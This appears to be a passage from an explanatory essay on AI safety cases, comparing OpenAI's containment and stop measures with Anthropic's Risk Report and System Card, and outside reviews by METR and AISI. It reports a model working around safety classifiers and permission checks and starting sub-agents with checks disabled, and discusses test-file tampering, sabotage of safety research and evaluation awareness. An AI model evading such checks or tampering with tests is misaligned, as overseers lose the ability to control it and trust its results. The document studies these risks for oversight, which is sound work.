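Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". The company wants such documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an aspiration. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI relies on containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

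Some of these safeguards can be described in precise claims. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically halts a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Anyone with access could test the 35-second claim by giving the order many times and timing each stop. Stopping this quickly limits damage but doesn't prevent it, since an agent that makes a tool call every five seconds can still make seven calls before it stops.

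Anthropic's claims are broader and mostly stated in words rather than numbers. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues from eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. A claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four weaker claims, in which Anthropic uses only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. One of the four claims rests on Anthropic's alignment assessment, which could be undermined if models recognize that they are being evaluated. The report lists this evaluation awareness among its limitations.

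These claims lack a numerical bound, so a result that would refute them is harder to identify. Evidence can still change them. In the September *System Card*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents. The same document reports that internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting sub-agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a coding session consists of 30 completions and such cases are spread evenly, they could still occur in up to 0.3% of sessions, or 3,000 in a million, plus any that the monitoring missed.

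Outside reviewers can check the argument, but their access limits what they can establish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. AISI ran its own tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, and its wording is a good example for the developer to follow. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 did not spontaneously attempt sabotage, but also that it tested a limited number of scenarios and can't rule out an effect of evaluation awareness.

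Most parts of a safety case do not require the assumption that the agent maximizes anything:

| Part of the argument | Does the agent have to be a maximizer? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| It changes test files in at most 0.1% of sessions | No | Real sessions resemble the tests |
| It cannot change test files because they are read-only | No | The agent cannot get around the block |
| Operators can stop it within 35 seconds | No | The agent cannot interfere with the stop |
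| It will leave tests alone on new kinds of task because it has an honest character | No | The character holds in new situations |
| It will leave tests alone on new kinds of task because its measure is correct dates | Yes | The developer has identified the right measure |
| It will accept a stop because it is uncertain about its objective | Yes | It weighs that uncertainty correctly |

The assumption is still useful as a worst case. A block that stops a careless agent may not stop one that searches for a way around it, so testers should try the block against a capable model instructed to get past it. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test its containment. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It considers its safeguards "likely" to mitigate most catastrophic harm from misalignment that is known or appears only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so for unknown pervasive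 misalignment. A fixed goal that an agent carried into every task would be an example of pervasive misalignment.

The developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by making the test files read-only. Her claim about those files then depends on a few lines of code and the operating system. She can use the 3,000 runs to test for something that file permissions can't prevent, such as special cases in the date function.
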